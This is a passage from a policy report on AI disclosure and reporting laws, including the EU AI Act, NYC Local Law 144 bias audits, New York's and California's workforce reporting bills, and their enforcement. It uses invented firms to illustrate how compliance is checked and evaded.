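Some users will also have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

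- the process in which the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- who is likely to be affected, and the risks to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

A bank could describe all of this without mentioning that loan officers used to make the decisions. An ordinary employer using AI to screen applicants would not have to write the assessment. Birch would not have to write one either, because the act does not list handling storm damage claims as a high-risk use.

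The bank must send its results to a regulator, but the public will not necessarily see them. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), written before the postponement, the Spanish consumer organisation CECU called for ways to challenge an assessment's results and for authorities that can act before harm occurs. It also noted that involving the public would take extra funding.

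The EU AI Act will require suppliers to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database and public authorities to register their use of them. Private users will not have to register their use, which makes the database less useful for tracking decisions. The public could therefore learn that a company sells software for ranking job applicants without learning which private employers use it.

### Colorado, Australia and New York

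Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required firms to assess high-risk AI systems every year. The assessments would have covered a system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination, but not the decision process it replaced. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Firms will have to give people notices and explanations, but will not have to write the assessments.

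Australia has chosen a duty that costs firms much less to meet. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the federal Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must state the kinds of personal information involved, and list separately the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds they contribute to in this way.

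That separation is close to a record of who decides. If Birch were Australian, it would probably have to list small claims among the decisions that a program makes alone. But it could move those claims to the other list by adding two hurried examiners. Nominal review is therefore a problem for this duty, as it is for Article 22 of the GDPR. The policy also does not have to include the number of decisions or the date a program took over.

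Researchers could recover some of that history by saving copies of the policies. If an insurer listed claims as partly automated in 2027 and fully automated in 2029, the change would show that people no longer took part in those decisions. The first policies cannot show whether systems already in use replaced people, because there will be no earlier list for comparison.

Disclosure also depends on organisations complying. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, describes research showing that many Australian government agencies had failed to report properly under a separate AI transparency policy. Private firms have more reason than agencies to keep their descriptions vague, because competitors can read their privacy policies.

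New York's proposed workforce stabilization act is closer to the Canadian model. It would require certain businesses to assess an AI system before deploying it and send the assessment to the state's Department of Labor. Deployment triggers the requirement, so a firm could have to file a report even if it kept all its staff.

### Recording the old process

The British standard is unusual in having a field for the process that came before the tool. A department can use it to explain that caseworkers read every application until the previous spring and that the tool now sorts them. But the field is free text, so another department could write "manual processing" without saying what its staff had decided.

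A pre-deployment assessment could collect the same information in numbers. Birch would record that 40 examiners decided 800 claims a day and spent an average of 24 minutes on each. It would also record that it plans to have the system decide 720 of those claims and the examiners 80. The firm already has these numbers, because it needs them to work out whether the system is worth buying.

The plan is only a prediction, and the firm has an interest in making it sound cautious. The firm might promise that examiners will read every refusal, then find that they don't have time to do so. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal to the Council of Europe by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), addresses part of this problem by having project teams involve the people affected and reassess the system when its design or surroundings change. That would be more reliable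 than a form completed once, but a small firm might struggle to do it for every system.

A less demanding version would repeat only the figures, once a year and after any change in what the system may decide. Suppose Birch later raised its limit from $5,000 to $10,000, which an engineer could do by changing one setting, and the system took over another 40 claims a day from examiners. Canada's directive would require a department to update its assessment because the system's scope had changed. If the original figures were attached, the update would show that the number of claims examiners decided each day fell from 800 to 80, and then to 40.

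## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires private employers to publish statistics about the AI tools they use in hiring and promotion. Researchers who searched for audits from 391 employers found 18, and they could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law.

### From coverage to notice

Linden, an invented chain of clinics in Manhattan, has 1,000 applicants for reception jobs and wants software to choose whom to interview. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the city's rules and guidance, Linden would go through four steps.

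1. Linden decides whether the law covers its software. The answer depends on how much weight its recruiters give the output, and Linden does not have to file it with anyone.
2. If the answer is yes, Linden makes sure that an independent auditor has tested the software within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use it, or have a financial interest in Linden or the supplier. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.
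3. Linden publishes a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It also gives the date on which it started using the software.
4. At least 10 business days before using the software, Linden tells applicants who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. A standing notice on its jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Linden doesn't have to offer one.

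An employer whose tool gets poor audit results can keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit law does not cover software that helps to dismiss staff or searches for potential candidates who have not applied.

Two of the published facts could help track decision roles. The starting date shows when the software began screening applicants, and the number of applicants gives some idea of how many decisions it affects. But Linden would not have to say who screened applicants before that date, or whether anyone now reads the applications the software rejects.

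### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor calculates it by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. Linden's results might look like this.

| Group | Applicants | Selected for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
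| Women | 600 | 180 | 30% | 0.75 |

Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women, but does not have to test for bias by age or disability.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some unreliable figures, but the smallest groups may get no ratio.

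For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all of them are men.

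Combining data from several employers can hide bias too. The city's example combines data in this way, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises it for blurring differences between positions and employers. Suppose the same software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. The ratio is 0.6 for women at the first company and for men at the second. In the combined data, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women are selected, so the ratio is 1.0.

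The ratio also does not measure who made the selections. It would be 0.75 for Linden's female applicants whether the software rejected 660 applicants that no recruiter ever saw or a recruiter read all 1,000 applications and reached the same results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. A law about substitution could require auditors to test both and compare the results name by name. With both sets of results, an auditor could calculate in minutes how often recruiters overrode the tool. If the software picked 340 people for interview, and Linden's recruiters dropped 5 of them and added 5 others, they changed 10 of its 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1%.

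### Searching 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, is the main study of whether employers publish anything. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and trained 155 students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the documents the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed any.

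| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The search probably missed some notices, because the students didn't submit applications and so couldn't see notices that employers email after someone applies. It took place four months after enforcement began, and the sample leans towards professional jobs, so the figures are weak evidence about shops or warehouses, or about what employers have posted since.

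An employer with no audit on its website might not use AI, might use a tool but give its score no more weight than an interview, which leaves it outside the law, or might owe an audit and be ignoring the law. The students found no audit in all three cases, a result the researchers call "null compliance". Even two employers with identical software can have different duties, because the law's test depends on how their recruiters use the output.

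Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but some employers had posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on hiring tools. That alone does not exempt an employer, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published fell below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report before the search began, and that report showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a motive to withhold a poor ratio, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue. The published ratios are therefore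 a poor guide to the tools in use, although the evidence does not prove that employers hide bad results.

The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, though it still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. These employers may have returned screening decisions to people, but nothing they publish under the law would show that.

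### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

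The 17 potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Because the violations are only potential and one company could account for several, the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The comparison is stronger evidence of problems with the department's review, since its reviewers had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

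All 32 companies had already published an audit. The department took their names from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so this review could not find an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing. The Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that the law might cover. The department had not been following up such leads.

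Enforcement depended on complaints, and hardly any came. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news article written with AI assistance, reports that the Comptroller counted two in two years. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says only that there were very few. In June 2025, the commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had not received a significant number (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga added that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for this law.

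Some complaints may have been misdirected. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

Misrouted calls can't be the main explanation for so few complaints, though. If three in four real callers had also failed to get through, and two complaints were received, people would have tried to complain only about eight times in two years, in a city of more than eight million.

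A likelier reason is that applicants seldom know they have anything to complain about. An applicant who gets a rejection email cannot tell whether software or a recruiter rejected them, and an employer that breaks the law by sending no notice also withholds the best clue that it used a tool. The city's guidance makes complaining harder by asking people to include the tool's name and type, since even a lawful notice does not have to name the tool. Connecticut's new act will require employers to give a tool's trade name, but Washington Legal Foundation reports that the requirement applies only from 1 October 2027.

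The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Under this law, such evidence would be scarce even if violations were common, because the employers most likely to be breaking the law are among those that post nothing, and the department had no routine way of finding them.

### What the city has changed since

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, regular use of the technology office's experts, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. But it declined to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised changes should help applicants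 who already suspect that an employer used a tool unlawfully, but they do much less about employers that have kept quiet about using one.

The department chose to act only on complaints as much because of resources as because of law. *Null Compliance* says the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The text of the law favours the Comptroller's reading, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation without a prior complaint.

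The department's position may have softened under new leadership. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. It also advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More analysts would help the department look for employers that unlawfully fail to make disclosures, but they would still have to determine whether the law applied to each employer.

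New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) comes closer to the subject of decision roles. It requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, both when they apply for jobs and in their daily work. The study could show, for example, that a benefits officer now approves a computer's proposals instead of assessing cases. But the law covers only people who work for the city, and it does not change private employers' duties under Local Law 144. The report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for completing the study.

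Another proposal, a bill Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026, would create an AI oversight office inside the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The office would have an online complaint portal and a duty to inform the public. According to Hoodline, it could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. Complaints would still come mainly from people who had found out that an AI system was involved.

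### Declaring "not covered, because"

A better remedy would be a negative declaration, in which an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply has to say so and explain why. Every employer above a certain size would file one of three things each year: an audit, a statement that it uses no such tool, or a statement that its tool is exempt because of how its recruiters use the output. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law, whatever software it used.

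*Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why the students might have found no audit or notice. A declaration would separate most of them.

| Why the students found nothing | What the employer would have to file |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | A statement that it uses none |
| It does not know about the law | A declaration, which would be visibly missing |
| It thinks its tool is outside the law | Its reason |
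| It is still looking for an auditor | An admission that it has no audit, so it must stop using the tool |
| It is withholding an audit | The audit, or a false statement |
| It sends notices by email or post | A copy of the notice |
| It has posted the documents where few people look | A link to them |

The department would need a list of employers to identify those that had not filed, and a central place to keep the filings. *Null Compliance* also recommends a common repository for the audits. A dishonest employer could still file a false statement, but the city would then have a specific claim to check.

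The reason has to include facts, because almost any employer could avoid the law by writing "a human makes the final decision." Linden, for example, might have to state that the software's score counts for 30% of an applicant's total and the interview for 70%, and that recruiters interviewed 200 people whom the software had ranked in the bottom half. An employer that wrote "we do not rely solely on the tool" would show that it had misunderstood the law, and the department could write back.

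The researchers mainly propose removing much of the employer's discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would work well for bias audits, but it would not be enough for a duty to report substitution, because what recruiters do with the score determines whether a person or the system makes the decision. A law creating such a duty could use a broad test for who must file and require employers to state on the form how people use the output.

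Birch, the fictional insurer, might declare that no substitution had occurred because its two hurried examiners approve every claim. If the form also required the number of claims and the number of reviewers, the department could see from the declaration itself that this reason was weak.

Negative declarations would put most of the paperwork on employers with little or nothing to report. Suppose the city required them from 10,000 employers, of which 8,000 use no hiring software of this kind and need half an hour to say so. The other 2,000 need four hours each to find out how their recruiters use the software. At $80 an hour, the first group would spend $320,000 a year and the second $640,000, an average of $96 per employer. Checking 100 declarations at 10 hours each would take the department about half of one employee's working year.

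These numbers are assumptions, and legal costs could easily exceed clerical costs. Rejected applicants could quote an employer's written description of its hiring process in court, so many employers would want a lawyer to read the declaration first. Two hours of review at $500 an hour for each of the 2,000 employers with software would add $2 million and roughly triple the total. Employers may also struggle to find every tool, since suppliers now build AI features into general office software.

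The city could reduce the burden by exempting small employers, which Local Law 144 does not do, and by letting other employers confirm last year's answer if nothing has changed. Reusing answers carries some risk, because recruiters can gradually come to depend on a tool without anyone deciding that they should. Asking for new figures every year, even when the stated reason stays the same, would make this growing dependence easier to see.

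## Checking reports and enforcing the duty

A firm can break a reporting duty by filing nothing or by filing something false. A labour department can find missing reports quickly by checking a list of employers, but it can detect a false report only by comparing it with other evidence, most of which the firm holds. The penalties in New York's AI Labor Information Act and California's layoff law apply mainly to missing reports.

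### What a firm loses by filing nothing

In the simplest model of compliance, a firm compares the cost of reporting with the expected penalty for not reporting, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. New York's bill, which still awaits Governor Hochul's decision, sets the fine at up to $500 a day. A firm that files a year late would owe at most $182,500, which is about $3,600 per employee for a company of 51 people and less than $2 for one of 100,000.

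Many firms would owe much less, because the bill gives them 90 days to correct a violation after the state notifies them. If a firm satisfies the labour commissioner in that time, the commissioner "shall waive or reduce" the penalty, according to the New York State Senate's text. This wording makes some relief compulsory, whatever the firm's reason for being late. *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Thompson Coburn, instead describes the relief as optional and calls it a "good faith" provision.

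Suppose Rowan, the invented online retailer with 1,000 employees, would spend $20,000 on its report, including legal advice. Rowan thinks the state has a 5% chance of noticing if the company files nothing. If caught, it would still have to write the report.

| If the state catches Rowan a year late | Rowan pays, including $20,000 for the report | Expected cost of not filing, at a 5% chance | Filing on time is cheaper if the chance exceeds |
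|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | $202,500 | $10,125 | 9.9% |
| Penalty halved | $111,250 | $5,563 | 18% |
| Penalty waived | $20,000 | $1,000 | Never |

If Rowan can count on a waiver, the size of the daily penalty makes no difference. Even at $5,000 a day, Rowan would at worst spend the $20,000 that filing on time would have cost. The commissioner can avoid this problem because the bill uses the word "reduce" and sets no minimum reduction. The commissioner could announce in advance that late filers will normally pay half.

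The model leaves out several reasons firms obey the law, such as cautious lawyers and directors who don't want a violation on record. It also treats the 5% as fixed, although a department that checked for missing reports could bring it close to 100%. Rowan could then gain only a delay. If the department sent its notices on 15 March, Rowan would have until 13 June to file, 16 days before the department's own annual report is due.

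A cure period is still useful for a small firm that first hears of the law when the notice arrives. Limiting the waiver to a firm's first violation would protect the small firm without giving Rowan a reason to wait every year.

### Filing a false zero

Rowan could instead file on time and report that AI displaced nobody, although its system took over the work of 30 refund assessors. The penalty applies to a business that "fails to report pursuant to the requirements of this section". On a narrow reading, Rowan has reported and owes nothing. On a broader reading, Rowan has failed to report, because the section requires an estimate and nobody calculated the zero.

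Even on the broader reading, the state would have to show that nobody at Rowan had tried to work out the number. The bill does not require firms to keep records of their calculations or have a named officer sign the report, and it sets up no audits. New York's criminal law separately forbids knowingly filing a false document with a public office, but a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a finance director knew a low figure was false if the director could defend the method that produced it.

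If the state did establish a violation, Rowan would apparently get the same 90 days to correct its report and the same relief. A false report would therefore carry no heavier penalty under the bill than a missing one, and the department would be much less likely to discover it. Legislators could change this by requiring firms to keep their workings for three years and excluding knowingly false reports from the 90-day correction period.

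### Back pay in California

California's layoff law has a stronger sanction because the employer may have to pay its workers as well as the state. An employer owes each worker it fails to notify back pay and the value of lost benefits for up to 60 days, or for half the number of days the person worked there if that is less, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1402*. The employer also faces a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the state and local officials. It avoids this penalty if it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

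Suppose Alder, the fictional insurer that laid off 60 typists, gave no notice and each typist earned $200 per working day. Sixty days contain about 43 working days, so Alder could owe $516,000 in back pay, plus benefits. Daily penalties for the same period would total at most $30,000.

Back pay also gives people a reason to look for violations. Employees, their representatives and local governments can sue, and a court can make the employer pay their legal fees if they win, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth. New York's bill would give workers no money and no right to sue.

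The consequences are less clear if Alder notifies everyone on time but leaves out the AI details that SB 951 requires. The back-pay section refers only to the paragraph on giving employees 60 days' written notice, and the penalty section refers only to the paragraph on notifying officials. In GovBuddy's copy of the law, the requirement to include AI details is in a separate subdivision that neither section mentions. Read literally, the law attaches no penalty to omitting them.

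Some lawyers read the notice duty more broadly. Barnes & Thornburg, writing about the contents that California added to the notice in 2026, warned that an employer could owe back pay if it failed to give a "compliant notice". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likewise describes the liability as applying to an employer that fails to give "the required" notice. A court could decide that a notice without the mandatory contents is not the required notice.

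The literal reading seems more likely to prevail when the notice arrives on time, because back pay makes up for the weeks of warning that workers did not get, and Alder's typists would have had all 60 days. No court has ruled on this, because the AI requirement applies only from January 2027. A cautious employer would probably include the details anyway, though one with more to hide might risk leaving them out. Describing a handwriting reader takes a few minutes, and avoiding even a 1% chance of owing $516,000 is worth about $5,000.

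A small separate penalty for missing details, similar to the drafts' penalty for unreported hiring stops, would have settled the question. The drafts, which CalMatters publishes, also let the Labor Commissioner enforce the notice requirements, but the final law has no such provision.

### Evidence beyond the report

A regulator that doubts a report can turn to seven other sources.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who holds it | How it fails |
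|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | Which account settled each case, when, and how long the file was open | The firm, and sometimes its software supplier | The firm deletes or edits them, or several people share an account |
| Permission settings | Whether the system could act without a person, and since when | The firm's engineers and the supplier | They show what the system could do, but not how often it did it |
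| Payroll and job descriptions | How many people held a role, and when they left or moved | The firm; tax authorities have some of the payroll data | Job titles stay the same after the work changes |
| Vendor contracts and invoices | What the firm bought and when | The firm and the supplier | An AI feature may come free with general office software |
| Worker testimony | What reviewers do with the system's output | Current and former staff | Each person sees part of the process, and some fear for their jobs |
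| Whistleblowers' documents | What managers knew and intended | Insiders | They reach the regulator by chance and may be incomplete |
| Statements to investors | That executives credited AI with savings or job cuts | The public, for listed companies | Executives may exaggerate what AI did |

Logs and permission settings are the best evidence of who makes a decision, but they come from the firm under investigation. Invoices can provide an independent count if the supplier charges for each automated decision. If Birch, the insurer that automated its small claims, paid for 180,000 decisions in a year, it could not credibly report that its system had made none.

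A department can use a supplier's records only if it knows who the supplier is. The final version of SB 951 does not require employers to name the supplier, so a department that received a notice mentioning only "handwriting recognition" would have to find the supplier itself.

Public statements help regulators choose whom to investigate. If a company credits AI with job cuts on an investor call but not in its layoff notice, a regulator has reason to ask for its contracts. But the contradiction does not prove a violation when the notice form is vague.

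Firms preparing for these laws may also create evidence that inspectors can use. Law360's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) suggests that employers put one person or team in charge of judging whether AI substantially affected a personnel decision, and stresses keeping thorough records. If a firm follows this advice, an inspector will know whom to interview and which records to request.

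### Whistleblowers

At Birch, the engineer who sets the limit for automatic decisions and the examiners who approve 360 files a day know things that a form may not cover. California and New York forbid employers from punishing workers who report suspected legal violations to the authorities. But that protection is hard to rely on when the reporting duty is vague. Because New York's bill does not define human oversight, an examiner who reports that nobody reads the files might struggle to identify a violation.

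Whistleblowers also have more financial reason to report a company that lies to investors than one that lies to a labour department. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. New York's bill offers no reward. Even if it offered 20%, an employee who exposed a year's violation at Rowan would get at most $36,500, and nothing if the commissioner waived the penalty.

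Giving staff a copy of the report would cost less than paying rewards. California's layoff notice goes to affected employees as well as the state, so a typist who reads an implausible explanation can object. New York's annual reports would go only to the department. If Birch gave its reviewers the lines describing their own work, two people who knew the truth would see any false statement.

### Checking one report

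Suppose a state requires firms to report who makes each type of decision. Birch reports that its two examiners approved all 180,000 small claims last year and that the system only made recommendations. An inspector could test this report as follows.

1. The inspector compares the report with payroll. Two examiners would have had about 80 seconds per claim, which is possible but suspicious.
2. The inspector, rather than Birch, picks 400 claims at random. For each one, Birch has to supply the log entry, which shows the account that approved the claim, when that account opened and closed the file, and any change to the outcome the system had proposed.
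3. The inspector compares the approval times with the examiners' timesheets and finds that 120 of the 400 approvals happened when neither examiner was at work.
4. The change history of the permission settings explains why. Before the year began, an engineer had set the system to release any claim that had waited four hours.
5. To test the log itself, the inspector checks some of the paid claims against bank records, and some of the refusals against the emails that claimants received. The times match.
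6. The inspector interviews the examiners separately, then asks Birch to respond. Birch might have an innocent explanation, such as an agency whose staff covered the nights. If it has none, it must correct the report.

From the sample, an inspector would estimate that the system settled about 54,000 claims without an examiner, with a 95% range of roughly 46,000 to 62,000. The inspector can therefore reject Birch's report without reading all 180,000 files. The other 280 claims in the sample are harder to classify. According to the log, an examiner's account approved them, but the inspector would need review times or tests with planted errors to judge whether the examiner had read them.

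### Paying for the inspectors

California's estimates for an earlier version of SB 951 give some idea of the cost. In May 2026 the Employment Development Department expected to spend $1.8 million at first and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The department also warned that it might not be feasible to start in January 2027 because of the changes needed to its computer systems. The Department of Industrial Relations was still reviewing the bill but expected to need more than $300,000 a year for enforcement staff. That version created separate notices for AI layoffs and for hiring stops, so the final law should cost less to run.

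If $300,000 paid for two inspectors who each worked 1,600 hours a year, they could complete about 107 thorough checks a year at 30 hours each. California has recently received about 1,500 layoff notices a year, so each notice would have a 7% chance of being checked if inspectors chose at random. Under the simple model, a penalty would have to exceed about $286,000 to deter a firm that saved $20,000 by lying, even if every check exposed the lie.

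Inspectors could do better by choosing their targets. If 200 of the 1,500 notices came from companies that had publicly credited AI with savings, the same two people could check about half of those, and a penalty above roughly $40,000 would be enough for that group. But companies would soon learn to say less in public, so the department would have to keep some checks random.

New York's department would also have little time to design its form before the first deadline in March. Thompson Coburn suggested in June that Hochul might call for the bill early to give the department more time, or negotiate a later deadline. With less than three months left, the later deadline looks more realistic.

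### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and objections on this ground can stop a disclosure bill before it reaches a court. Such an objection contributed to Hochul's veto of the bill on AI accuracy warnings on 20 November 2026. Two legislators introduced the bill after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, Campbell reported, and some systems, including ChatGPT, already show such a warning.

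Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta told Hochul that the bill might be unconstitutional. She raised a similar concern in her veto statement. The veto is evidence of how one governor weighs the legal risk, but a court could decide differently. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, hopes to agree on a narrower bill with her next year.

A duty to report who makes decisions has a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, though the case law is mixed. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test and allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. Those reports went to the state's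 attorney general, so sending a report to an official does not by itself avoid the constitutional problem.

The number of claims that a system settled is a fact about a firm's operations. A firm's estimate of how much of a layoff AI caused is closer to an opinion, and its view of whether human oversight is adequate is closer still. Requiring firms to report who decides therefore looks easier to defend than requiring them to explain why jobs disappeared. The reporting form's designers could strengthen the case by asking for counts and review times, and leaving the department to judge whether a review was nominal.

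### Trade secrets

Firms can also object that a report would expose valuable information. How strong this objection is depends on what the report asks. A competitor would learn from Birch's figures that automated claims handling works at a large scale, but it could not use them to copy the system. Birch's fraud detection rules would be far more useful to competitors and fraudsters, but nobody needs those rules to find out whether a person or a system decides.

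New York's bill does not protect individual reports from disclosure, so requests for them would fall under the state's freedom of information law. That law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would substantially harm a firm's competitive position, but a firm would not know in advance whether officials would apply these exemptions to its report.

### Federal preemption

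Congress can override state AI laws, but it appears not to have passed a general statute doing so as of 5 December 2026. President Trump has tried to discourage such laws through Executive Order 14365, issued on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the commerce secretary to review them within 90 days and restrict funding to states whose laws the administration finds objectionable. The order does not cancel any state law, and according to Law360, employers must keep complying unless a court orders otherwise.

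A draft federal framework from June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). States might still be able to require insurers to report who decides their claims, because such reports describe how an insurer uses AI rather than how anyone developed it. That would depend on the final wording, and companies would have an incentive to argue for a broad reading of the ban.

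The No Robot Bosses Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in December 2025, would create a federal duty for employers with 11 or more staff to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions and provide independent human oversight of its output. If Congress passed a duty like this and also overrode state disclosure laws, firms would have one set of rules, but states could lose the power to ask about the use of AI in decisions on insurance claims or loans, which the bill does not cover.

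### Filing in confidence

Confidential filing would address several of the objections. Each firm would send its figures to the department, which would publish only the totals for each industry and region. Competitors would not see Birch's figures, and Birch would not have to tell its customers anything, which weakens the compelled-speech argument but does not remove it. Executives might also be more willing to tell an official bound by confidentiality that software had replaced their examiners' judgment than to announce it publicly.

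The department would still have to withhold totals for very small groups. If a county had only two insurers, for example, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Confidentiality would not reduce the cost of preparing reports or protect a state law from preemption.

Confidentiality would also prevent outsiders from checking the reports. Researchers and state auditors could examine New York City's hiring audits because employers had to post them. With confidential filing, claimants could not compare Birch's report with their own experience. If a large insurer falsely reported zero, the industry's total would be too low, and no one outside the department could trace the error. Birch would also have less to fear from admitting that it had handed its small claims to AI, so reporting would put less pressure on it to keep people in charge.

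A state could recover some of those checks by publishing the names of the firms that had filed, which would show who had not filed without revealing any figures. The state could also require each firm to show employees the entry on their own decision role. Employees might pass those entries to a journalist or a competitor, so the entries should contain only the number of decisions and who had the final say.

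## How firms can comply and still hide the change

Birch, the fictional insurer whose AI system settles its small claims, could legally keep that fact off the record. It would only have to arrange its staff, contracts and job titles so that no rule required it to report. An inspector can catch a firm that fails to file a required report or files a false one, but Birch would have done neither. Legislators cannot simply ban such arrangements, because firms also have ordinary business reasons for many of them.

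### Staying under a threshold

California's layoff law applies when an employer dismisses 50 or more people within 30 days. An insurer with 200 examiners at one site could dismiss 45 on 1 March and 45 more on 1 May without having to notify the state. A longer counting period would make this harder. Federal law already adds up smaller layoffs at a site over 90 days, unless the employer can show they had separate causes. With a longer period, though, an employer that did not foresee the May cuts may learn too late that it should have given notice of the March ones.

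Company-size thresholds create a similar loophole. French companies take on extra duties at 50 employees, including a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a profit-sharing plan and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for manufacturers, and found a cluster of firms at 49 employees and far fewer at 50. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. They concluded that many firms had stayed small to avoid the duties, at a cost to the French economy of up to 3.4% of GDP.

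But firms declare their own headcount in those tax records. *Do French companies under-report their workforce* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated headcount from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the cluster at 49 disappeared. Many firms had grown past the threshold but declared a smaller number. The share of firms that understated their size rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Garicano and colleagues found a fainter drop at 50 in payroll data, so some firms may really have stopped hiring.

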